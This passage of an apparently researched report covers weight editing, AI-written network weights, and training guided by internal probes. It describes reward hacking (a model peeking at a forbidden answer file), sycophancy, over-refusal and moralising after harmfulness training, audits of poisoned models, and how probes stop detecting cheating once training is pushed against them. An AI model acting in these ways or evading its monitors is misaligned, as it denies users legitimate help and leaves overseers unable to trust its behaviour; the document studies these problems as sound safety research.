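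They also made many edits to the same model, one after another, as a firm would have to do to keep a model up to date. The methods they tried had failed drastically by 1,000 edits. The leak in ROME's formula gives one reason to expect this. Suppose each of 999 later edits passes 5 per cent of its change to the first edited fact, and the changes are equal in size and point in unrelated directions. The leaked changes partly cancel, so their combined interference with the first fact is 0.05 × √999, or about 1.6 times the size of the first edit.

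Testing has since expanded from facts to other kinds of repair. *WeightBench* (2026) measures whether language models can read, fix and write the weights of other networks under a strict limit on the size of the edit, which is meant to prevent brute-force trial and error. The models wrote working control networks from scratch, but they were not precise enough to patch faults in large language models or compress them without "catastrophic collateral damage".

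A firm that only needs a model to give the firm's new address is better off putting the address in the prompt. Editing the weights makes more sense when the change has to apply to every request, when the model's owner can't control the prompt, or when the aim is to remove something that a prompt could only tell the model to ignore.

### Removing German and keeping Dutch

The edit that, by Balsam's account, removed a model's German but left its Dutch used a technique called parameter decomposition. An SAE divides a layer's activations into features, whereas parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into simple components. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey rewrite a weight matrix as a sum:

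W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component adds its vector *u* to the output, scaled by how far the input extends along its direction *v*. A matrix can be split into such components in infinitely many ways, so an algorithm searches for a split that meets three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary for any given input, and switching off the unnecessary ones, fully or partly and in random combinations, should barely change the model's output. The third condition makes a causal test part of the search, whereas ordinary SAE training includes no such test.

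If some components are necessary only for German text, an engineer can subtract them from *W*. Removing German without damaging Dutch would be impressive, because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar and are hard to separate. A less selective method would damage both.

The podcast's notes describe the method as "parameter decomposition plus targeted training", so at least part of the change came from further training. To find out what the decomposition contributed, someone would have to train a second model the same amount without it, then compare how much German each model lost and how much Dutch each kept. A second useful test would be to see whether a few hundred German sentences restore the edited model's German. If they do, the edit blocked access to the language without erasing it. That hardly matters to a company that only wants tidy output, but it is important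 if the model was meant to forget how to make a weapon.

### Repairing a collapsed training run

The Silico user whose reinforcement learning run had collapsed, so that every attempt opened with the same token, also had to remove something from the model. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing attempts that differ. If every attempt begins the same way, the run produces no evidence of how a different opening would have scored, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem.

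An edit suits this kind of fault. One output had crowded out the others, but the rest of what the model had learned was presumably still there. The user could also check the repair immediately by counting the first tokens. The public account doesn't cover whether the repaired run then reached the score a fresh run would have, which determines how much money the edit saved.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

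The most publicised weight edit of 2026 is similar. On 2 November, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without ordinary training. Astra changed only 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score rose about sixfold. That rise does not by itself show that Astra taught Qwen mathematics.

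Astra stopped Qwen, a small model, from repeating itself, which it tended to do until it reached its token limit. In an early sample, 85 of 96 answers reached the 32,768-token limit, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Astra could read and change the weights using Python, and could run Qwen on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It found that layers 15 and 19 were adding a direction associated with repetition, and changed weights in those layers to weaken it. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

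| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |

The share of mathematics answers that Qwen finished within the limit rose by 60 points, and its score rose by 40. The extra finished answers could therefore account for the whole gain, without any new knowledge of mathematics. They could also explain the improvement in following instructions, since a model that never finishes can't follow an instruction about its answer. The MIT team tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. IT之家 reports that the team concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle to using abilities a model already has, but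 won't necessarily create abilities it lacks.

Astra practised on training problems, and the gains from the edit carried over to separate tests, including one that wasn't about mathematics. It is less clear that these gains required editing weights. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a user can often break a loop by changing how random the choice is or penalising repetition, without changing the model. The MIT team used the same settings before and after the edit, as the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) points out, so the edit caused the difference under those settings. But the critic Curtis Pyke found that the gain shrinks sharply under others. A buyer would want to see the edited model compared with the original at the original's best settings, as well as at those where it loops.

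Editing only a few weights can still badly damage a model. *Superweight surgery* reports that setting one of OLMo-1B's roughly one billion weights to zero made the model collapse. A small trained patch then recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance, using a direction at right angles to the original rather than restoring the missing weight's role.

### What the Alan Turing Institute repeated

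Repairing Qwen was one of several demonstrations in the MIT post. Astra also read the weights of a small network and, with no other information, named the game the network had been trained to play. It also wrote the weights of game-playing networks from scratch. These results drew the most excited claims, because an AI system that understood raw weights might be able to edit any model without SAEs, probes or Goodfire.

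The day after the post appeared, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to repeat its experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reran the reading and writing experiments but not the edit to Qwen.

| Test | MIT | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 517 points | 514, 550 and 307 points |
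| Write a network that plays Asterix | 53 points | 66 points on average |
| Write a network that plays Seaquest | 53 points | 26 points |
| Name the game from a network's weights | Reported success | 12 correct out of 12 |
| Repair Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.9% to 48.1% | Not attempted |

Astra did write working networks, and it wasn't copying one from memory. When researchers asked for one network for a mirrored version of Breakout and another for an upside-down version, the new networks averaged 515 points, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

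The networks were ordinary programs written as weights. For Breakout, Astra worked out where the ball would land and then set weights that moved the paddle there. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were not zero. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the team tested. The method did much worse when no simple program could do the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 97 per cent for normal training.

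Most of what companies want to change in a language model, such as flattery, is more like recognising a digit than moving a paddle, because nobody can write down the program for it.

Reading weights also had limits. In the original games, each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, so a person can see where things are from a simple heat map of the weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games of their own and asked Astra to describe them. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and identified the game, but it wrongly described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it. The player had to stand on the mole and choose the action that normally does nothing.

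*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. Claude correctly noticed that one network's outputs fell into two groups, the vehicles and animals in a well-known image dataset. The experimenter then shuffled the order of the outputs. Claude still found the groups, but it named the classes according to the usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Someone who relied on those names to weaken "bird" would have weakened "aeroplane" instead.

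The Turing team also tried an audit with language models they had sabotaged themselves. They gave Astra the weights of two small models as plain text, with no way to run them, and asked which one was poisoned.

| Sabotaged model | Astra's correct choices | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
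| Small add-on that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |

The percentages assume independent trials, so the last row needs extra caution because its 32 trials reused the same four add-ons. Even when Astra picked the right model, it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour or described the behaviour correctly. In one case it concluded that the model had learned to stop early, when the sabotage actually made the model write gibberish. Picking the right model is enough to justify inspecting it more closely, but not to justify editing it, because an engineer has to know what to remove.

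Astra did better when it could measure what a model does as it runs, instead of only reading its weights. In the MIT post, it couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was the flatterer, but it could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, the numbers that show which earlier tokens a model draws on. The successful edit to Qwen also relied on running the model and measuring its activations. Neel Nanda thinks Astra is surprisingly capable at old-fashioned interpretability research, and that nothing spooky is going on. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

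The replication team acknowledges several weaknesses. Most results come from one to five runs, and all the networks were small. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, two of the models under test, wrote most of the code, and no one independent has reviewed it.

### Repairs without a language model

If Astra's successful edit only found a direction for repetition and weakened it, a fixed procedure might work as well. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) presents one that looks for abnormal weights, measures how activations differ between good and bad runs, and applies one of a few standard repairs. It then tests the edited model for the fault and for abilities that should stay the same, and restores the old weights if either test fails.

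One of the repairs deals with models that reason for too long. These models write out their reasoning first and then produce a marker that ends it, after which they give the answer. Like every token, the marker has its own list of output weights, *w*. Its score at any moment is the dot product of *w* with the current activations *h*, and a higher score makes the model more likely to stop reasoning. Yao's procedure changes the list to

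w + γd

where *d* is a direction and γ is a strength. This adds γ(d·h) to the marker's score. Yao chooses *d* so that d·h is large when the model is repeating itself, and exactly zero for the average activations at the start of a derivation and after a final answer. If γ is 1.5 and d·h is 2 during a loop, the marker gains 3 points in the loop and none in the average normal state. ROME can only reduce its leak, while this edit removes the leak completely for the averages that Yao chose to protect. An individual prompt can still differ from the average, so the edit may cut some useful reasoning short.

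Yao computed the direction from eight practice runs on mathematics problems and tested it on DeepSeek-R1-0528-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens per answer, the edited model solved 84.2 per cent of a set of programming problems, although the practice runs contained no programming. That was 14.6 percentage points higher than a method that forces the model to stop and reserves 512 tokens for the answer. Most weight edits have weaker evidence of generalisation. But the result depends on which practice runs are used. Only three of the five samples Yao tried produced an edit that passed the procedure's own checks, and those three averaged 75.4 per cent.

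Yao also let the procedure choose the type of repair without being given the fault. It chose well 83.3 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for a language model with 27 billion parameters and the same tools. That model is much weaker than Astra, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed procedure would beat the best editor available. Still, the result makes a fixed procedure sensible to try before running a frontier model for twenty hours.

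If two inputs produce identical activations by the time they reach a layer, no editor can make the model treat them differently by changing that layer's weights. Yao proves more generally that an edit to one layer can only use the distinctions that earlier layers already make. This may be why Gemma gained so little from Astra's attempts. A model that gets its algebra wrong may have no direction for the correct result anywhere in its activations, in which case it needs training that changes many layers together.

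Companies have begun to package these methods anyway. Cmpnd has released a prototype, dspy-wsp, for developers who use DSPy, a toolkit for building programs out of calls to language models. The developer supplies a program and a way of scoring its output, and a frontier model edits the weights of the smaller model inside the program. Razzaq reports in *Cmpnd Releases dspy-wsp* that $5 to $10 of calls to Astra improved every decision model Cmpnd tried. Cmpnd ran these tests itself, and they measure the same score the tool was set to raise. Yao's procedure at least rejects edits that damage performance on a second set of tasks, and developers using dspy-wsp would be wise to keep a second set too.

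## Using internal signals to guide training

Steering and weight edits correct a model after it has learned a fault in training. If the developer trains the model again, the fault may return and need another repair. In more recent research, Goodfire uses activations to guide training, aiming to prevent the model from learning the fault.

### Intentional design

Goodfire calls this plan intentional design, and its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, set it out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers usually train a model, test it, change the data or the reward, and train it again. They find out what a set of examples taught the model only after training, and only if a test happens to cover it. McGrath wants developers to see what each example would teach and choose which lessons the model keeps.

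His example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. During training, an algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would affect its error on the text. Goodfire takes the dot product of the gradient at one layer with the direction of each SAE feature, and gives more weight to features that are active. This produces a list of labelled features that training on the text would strengthen, including arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer would probably want to keep only the arithmetic.

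Subtracting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work. The text is still full of pirate speech, so predicting it still reduces the error, and the model learns it through another direction. McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent, the algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To follow his principle, a method has to change how far the error falls when the model learns the unwanted behaviour. He says that suitable algorithms exist, but the essay doesn't show one working on the pirate text. He also concedes that current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours, and that features can change meaning during training, so their labels may go out of date.

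### Probes that grade corrections

Goodfire first demonstrated the idea on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, but checking a claim requires a person or a language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for millions of attempts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the graders instead. They tested this method, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), on Google's Gemma-3-12B.

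| Probe | What it examines | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Each token and the one before it | Whether both belong to the same factual claim |
| Classification | A whole claim | Whether the claim is false |
| Correction | The model's attempt to correct a claim | Whether the attempt replaces the error with a true statement |
| Retraction | The model's attempt to withdraw a claim | Whether it withdraws the part that was wrong |

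To train the probes, the team had Gemma answer about 20,000 questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web to check nearly 5 million claims in the answers and found 23 per cent of them unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Gemma withdrew claims properly 69 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent of its corrections were right.

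During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and the first two probes flag any claim that seems at least 70 per cent likely to be false. In a separate exchange, the model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim. The correction or retraction probe grades each reply, and the original Gemma checks that the reply is readable and specific. The algorithm then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team reduced the reward for withdrawals to about two thirds.

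RLFR follows the principle of not fighting gradient descent by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training. The frozen copy processes the text that the model being trained writes, so that model can raise its score only by writing different text. If training could also change the activations that the probes measure, it might raise the score without changing the text.

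Using probes made the training much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 steps, compared with $3,818 for grading with the probes. *Features as Rewards*, a summary on Goodfire's website, gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for the full run of about 360 steps and doesn't explain the difference.

Neither figure seems to include the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 of Gemma's replies, checking every claim twice in batches of ten. At the paper's price of $35 per thousand searches, the searches would cost about $58,000 if each request used one. Goodfire can reuse the probes, but a customer who wants to change a different behaviour would need new labels.

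### What the 58 per cent consists of

Goodfire's headline result is that hallucinations fell by 58 per cent when a trained model ran together with the probes, which pick the best of 32 replies to each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues tested this system on 999 new questions that called for long answers, each containing about 63 claims. Their averages over three runs show where the reduction came from.

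| Stage | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | None |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after counting the claims it put right and the true claims it spoiled | 7.4 | 58% |

The first 10 points come from the changed model itself. The training rewarded only the replies to flagged claims, so the improvement in the model's ordinary answers was a side effect. This is modest evidence that the training generalised.

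Another 35 points come from placing corrections in the text. After a flagged claim, the model interrupts itself with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and corrects or withdraws the claim. The correction becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, which then contains fewer false claims. Corrections by the original Gemma also reduced later errors by about 25 points, so much of this effect doesn't depend on the training.

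The last 12.5 points come directly from the corrections. The probes caught about 5.4 of the 9.6 remaining false claims, and the model corrected or withdrew 3.1 of those. It also changed 0.9 true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, for a net gain of 2.2.

A buyer who runs the trained model without the probes gets only the first 10 points. The paper also reports a 31 per cent reduction for a version "without inline interventions", but this version still runs the probes and writes the corrections, storing them separately from the answer. About 21 of its 31 points come from these stored corrections, which help a reader only if the product displays them.

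| What the buyer runs | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes, corrections in the text | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections stored separately | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on graded replies, with probes, corrections in the text | 39% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections in the text, best of 32 | 58% |

The fine-tuned model is a useful comparison because it learned from the same labelled replies by ordinary training. Without the probes, it made as many false claims as the original model, so reinforcement learning added a benefit that ordinary training did not. However, the team tested the fine-tuned model in only one run.

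Choosing the best of 32 replies added little. By the paper's formula, a single reply gives a reduction of about 57 per cent. A buyer could therefore avoid most of the extra computation but would still need the probes.

The side effects of the trained model alone look small. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed close to the original's, and the largest drop was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. It made as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer, and Gemini rated its answers better about half the time.

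The version that achieves 58 per cent has more visible side effects. Its answers contain about six interruptions each. In about 3 per cent of answers, a wrong correction near the start derailed the rest. One answer about a real Supreme Court case contained a valid correction of a detail, then a statement that the model did not recognise the case, followed by repeated retractions.

Training also made the model abandon true claims too easily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma maintained it 38 per cent of the time with a single reply, while the trained model almost never did. The reward rules gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a true one.

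Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final test. If it made the same mistake both times, the system could learn the mistake and Gemini would then mark it as correct. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this, but an independent grader would make the result more convincing.

### Mechanistic Shaping

In November 2026 Goodfire published a more general method, Mechanistic Shaping. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

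L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, R is its error on the task, ω measures the unwanted behaviour using activations, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, training allows more error on the task to reduce the behaviour further.

The penalty can apply to what a model expresses or to what it relies on. A penalty on expression limits how much of a concept appears in the model's output or activations. For example, a chatbot has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, but it shouldn't write harmful text. A penalty on reliance limits how much the model uses a concept to reach a result. A model that scores résumés may need to represent an applicant's gender, for example to write a letter with the right pronoun, but its score shouldn't depend on gender.

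Suppose the résumé model represents experience with one activation and gender with another, and calculates

score = 0.8 × experience + 0.3 × gender

If the gender activation changes by 1, the score changes by 0.3. The simplest reliance penalty squares this weight, which gives 0.09, and a λ of 10 adds 0.9 to the training loss. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the weight to 0 without changing the gender activation.

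Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so Fel and colleagues measure how the score changes along a concept's direction, usually computed as a difference of means. The penalty applies only to that direction, so a model that no longer uses the gender direction might still give lower scores for career breaks or membership of a women's sports team if it represents these along other directions. The researchers use résumés only to explain the idea, and their experiments are on other tasks.

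### Misleading clues in images

The clearest test of reliance used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, all the water birds appeared over water and all the land birds over land, so a model could label every training image correctly from the background alone.

Fel and colleagues tested the models on all four combinations of bird and background, and reported accuracy on the combination with the lowest score. The image model DINOv2 scored 51.6 per cent with ordinary training. Versions trained with a reliance penalty on the last layer scored between 93 and 97.7 per cent, so the penalty added a preference that the labels did not provide.

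The researchers computed the background direction from 64 birds, each pictured on both backgrounds, so someone first had to suspect the background and build pairs of images that differed only in background. The choice of direction also affected accuracy. In a version where most of the model stayed fixed, a difference of means gave about 90 per cent accuracy, and a probe's direction gave about 80 per cent. AxBench found a similar gap between directions that detect a concept and directions that change behaviour.

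Some rules can also depend on the image. The team trained a classifier for a breed of spaniel to rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears otherwise. No one had to label the images for this rule, because SAE features detected the tongue and the ears.

In a medical experiment, researchers tried to find the misleading clue automatically. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on X-rays, so a model can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers trained a classifier on images in which drains and collapsed lungs always appeared together. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 score how likely each of 120 SAE features was to be a false clue. Claude picked out drains, heart-monitor leads and text at the edge of the image. In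 several versions, penalising the classifier for relying on these features made it perform at least as well as the one trained on balanced data.

This suggests that an AI agent can do some of the searching that a person did for the birds, but it doesn't show that the classifier is good enough for a hospital. The balanced score of 56 per cent on the worst group is barely better than chance, and each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

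### Agreement with users

The sycophancy experiment is closer to what a seller of chatbots might want. Fel and colleagues worked with OLMo, a family of open language models, during a stage of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that this stage makes OLMo 3 much more likely to give in to users. In their test, the model answers a factual question, the user says the answer is wrong, and the researchers count how often the model changes it.

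The cause is hard to find in the training data. A language model judge labelled fewer than 1 per cent of the examples as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than preferred ones. A likely explanation is that most preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and most rejected ones from a small Qwen model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so OLMo may have learned the difference between the two even though it is visible in few individual answers.

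Fel and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction and penalised the model when its preference between two answers relied on that direction. The version of the penalty that worked multiplied the model's sensitivity to the direction by how strongly sycophancy was present. With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it was before this training stage but learned nearly everything else the stage normally teaches, judging by six benchmarks. Filtering the data or lowering the reward for sycophantic answers did little better than training more slowly.

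The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1, so customers might be able to find a suitable setting without many expensive runs. But several other versions of the penalty failed, including some that had worked on the birds, so customers can't assume that every reliance penalty will work.

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on this measure. As with Fein and colleagues' reward models, a buyer should also check whether the model still agrees when the user is right.

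### Peeking at the answers

For reward hacking (scoring well by cheating), the team used a penalty on expression in the experiment with the forbidden file of answers. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the prompt gave a range that contained the target.

The model made 32 attempts at each puzzle. The researchers scored each attempt by its highest token projection on a direction for cheating, then compared that score with those of the other attempts. An attempt one standard deviation above the average lost up to 0.4 points. A model that peeks and solves the puzzle on its first try might therefore earn 0.6 instead of the full reward of 1, while an honest solution one standard deviation below the average would earn 1.4.

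With the ordinary reward, the share of attempts that peeked rose from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. With the penalty, peeking nearly stopped, and by the end of training the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles without opening the file. This high score may reflect a second shortcut as well as better arithmetic, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a model could earn full marks by noticing this pattern.

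The models then played chess puzzles without further training. Another forbidden file contained the best move.

| Earlier training on number puzzles | Peeked in chess | Solved chess puzzles honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty based on the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty based on a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

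Training with the ordinary reward made the cheating much worse than in the original model. The penalised models' honest solving rates are reassuring, because a model could also avoid peeking by giving up.

Less peeking doesn't fully explain the rise in honest solutions. The original model solved 26 per cent of all chess puzzles honestly, or about 37 per cent of those where it didn't peek. The shaped models solved a larger share of the puzzles where they didn't peek, perhaps because the number puzzles had taught them to keep trying with the tools they were allowed to use.

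The effect carried over to a new game, but that game offered almost the same temptation, a forbidden file containing the answer. A coding model can cheat in other ways, such as rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass. There is some hope that the penalty would help there too, because the researchers computed the direction for one version from examples of cheating in software work, and that version still stopped the peeking.

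Another experiment shows what can go wrong when the internal signal is the whole reward. Fel and colleagues trained two older models, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without its usual refusals, to avoid an internal direction for harmful answers. On a standard set of harmful requests, their harmfulness scores fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. But the models also began to refuse harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. On prompts that the researchers hadn't used to choose the best version, the share answered fell from 91 to 67 per cent for Mistral and from 89 to 81 per cent for Llama. With much longer training, answers turned into repeated refusals or long moralising passages, which still scored well.

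### Two earlier methods

Persona vectors and concept ablation fine-tuning, both from 2025, also use directions to control what a model learns. Goodfire lists concept ablation and preventative steering, a technique based on persona vectors, among the influences on intentional design.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to build one. The software starts from a written description of the trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the two averages. Engineers can then use the vector to monitor the trait or steer the finished model.

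Engineers can also add the vector for a trait, such as flattery, during fine-tuning. This sounds backwards, because it makes the model more flattering during training so that it will be less flattering afterwards. Suppose flattering examples would push the model's projection on the "flattery" vector from 1 to 4. If engineers add 3 during training, the model can fit the examples without changing its weights in that direction. When they stop adding the vector, the projection goes back to 1.

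Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues, removes the direction for an unwanted concept from a model's activations during training, so the model has to fit the examples without it. This is meant to keep the model from learning to use the concept in new situations.

The sycophancy experiment directly tests whether preventative steering generalises, because OLMo trained on pairs of answers and was tested on how it responded when users challenged it. The method did moderately well. It reduced sycophancy with less loss of ability than filtering the data, but did not perform as well as the best reliance penalty.

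Fel and colleagues didn't include concept ablation in their main comparison on sycophancy, but their bird experiments tested similar methods that remove the background direction. When the image model's earlier layers were frozen, these methods handled unfamiliar combinations of bird and background about as well as the penalties did. The penalties did better when the whole model could change and the researchers intervened at a middle layer. Fel and colleagues also used a small mathematical model to show why removing a fixed direction can fail. The task still rewards use of the concept, so training rebuilds the concept along another direction, much as McGrath described for pirate speech.

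These results make concept ablation look riskier for long training runs that change many layers. They don't show which of the two methods generalises further, since one result concerns chatbots and the other photographs. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of the same language model on the same data, one with each method, and test them on the same new situations.

### Scale and human effort

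The largest model in the Mechanistic Shaping experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the cheating experiment used one with 9 billion. Fel told Booth of TIME that he expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. The sycophancy results are consistent with this, but they cover only three model sizes and one behaviour. The moralising answers suggest that the length of training may matter as much as model size, and leading companies train their models for far longer than these experiments did.

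Naomi Saphra, who studies language model interpretability at Boston University and commented on a draft of the paper, told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough". She thinks the method's practical use depends partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

That effort varied a lot between Goodfire's experiments. The bird penalty needed only 64 birds pictured on two backgrounds, because the researchers already knew what was wrong. RLFR needed millions of labelled claims, several probes and rules to keep the model from withdrawing everything. In the X-ray experiment, Claude took over the search for misleading features, but people still chose the disease, built the balanced test set and decided what counted as misleading. A customer who can't yet say what is wrong with a model would have to do that work before training.

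## Whether probes stay accurate after models are trained against them

Goodfire's training methods need a probe or a direction that detects the unwanted behaviour, but training may make that detector unreliable for monitoring the finished model. If a model loses reward whenever a probe detects cheating, training can lower the penalty either by making the model cheat less or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. The probe's readings look the same in both cases, so a developer who keeps using it as a monitor could miss that the model still cheats.

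This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Fel and colleagues call the problem circumvention. They avoid words that suggest hiding because training only adjusts the weights to lower the error, and the model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

### How a penalty reaches the weights

Suppose a model cheats in half its attempts, and a probe gives every cheating attempt a score of 4 and every honest one a score of 0. The average penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training could halve it by making cheating half as common, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. It could also leave the cheating alone and halve the score, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. For small adjustments, the change in the penalty is roughly

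(change in cheating rate × score) + (cheating rate × change in score)

When developers apply the penalty only through the reward, the training algorithm treats each probe score as a fixed number. It then uses only the left-hand term, which makes high-scoring attempts rarer. Developers can also send gradients through the probe. The algorithm then also calculates the right-hand term, which is how each weight affects the score of text the model has already written. Training can therefore lower the score without changing the text.

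A probe that reads the model being trained can lose accuracy even when training uses only the reward, because every update to the weights also changes the activations. RLFR avoided this by scoring text with a frozen copy of the model, and Goodfire reports that its probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still "monitorable" depends on how much of the monitor its owner is willing to replace, and Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels.

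| Level | Monitor | What it means if this monitor works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | A monitor already in use can stay in use |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still there in a simple form, but the old probe may be out of date |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer contains the concept, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss |
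| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The concept is readable somewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The behaviour is visible from outside, whatever the internals contain |

Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples. Researchers have published large collections of harmful answers, but examples of a kind of deception that nobody has yet caught are much harder to find. Researchers may therefore fail in practice to detect a concept that can be read only with a new probe.

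### When the original probe survived

Fel and colleagues tested the original probes on labelled texts they had kept out of training, running each text through the trained model to get new activations. The table gives AUC for sycophancy and harmful answers. For cheating, it gives balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on cheating and on honest examples. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

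| Experiment | How the penalty reached the model | Original probe before | Original probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, OLMo | Reliance penalty in the training loss | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Cheating on number puzzles, Qwen | Reward alone | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Cheating on number puzzles, Qwen | Reward, plus gradients through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral and Llama | Reward alone | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |
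| Harmful answers, Mistral and Llama | Gradients through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 |

The original probes lost some accuracy when the penalty was applied through the reward, and most of their usefulness when gradients passed through the probe score. The model stopped cheating on the puzzles in both cases, so its good behaviour did not show that the original probes still worked. New linear probes recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. They scored 0.97 to 0.98 on cheating and 0.84 to 0.86 on harmful answers, and they detected sycophancy perfectly.

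Another experiment supports the view that the gradients caused the damage. One method had left Mistral's original probe with a score of 0.82. When the team added a penalty whose gradients passed through that probe, the score fell to 0.67. On Llama, the same addition lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.74. Each result comes from a single run.

Longer training reduced the original probe's accuracy further. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, Mistral's original probe scored 0.30, meaning it ranked a harmful answer below a safe one 70 per cent of the time. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so keeping a spare probe at another of those layers would not have solved the problem.

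The harmfulness experiments build on a method from Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They passed gradients through probes and compared fixed probes with probes updated after every change to the model. With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probes reduced harmfulness much further, but many answers to harmful requests became disrupted text. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent.

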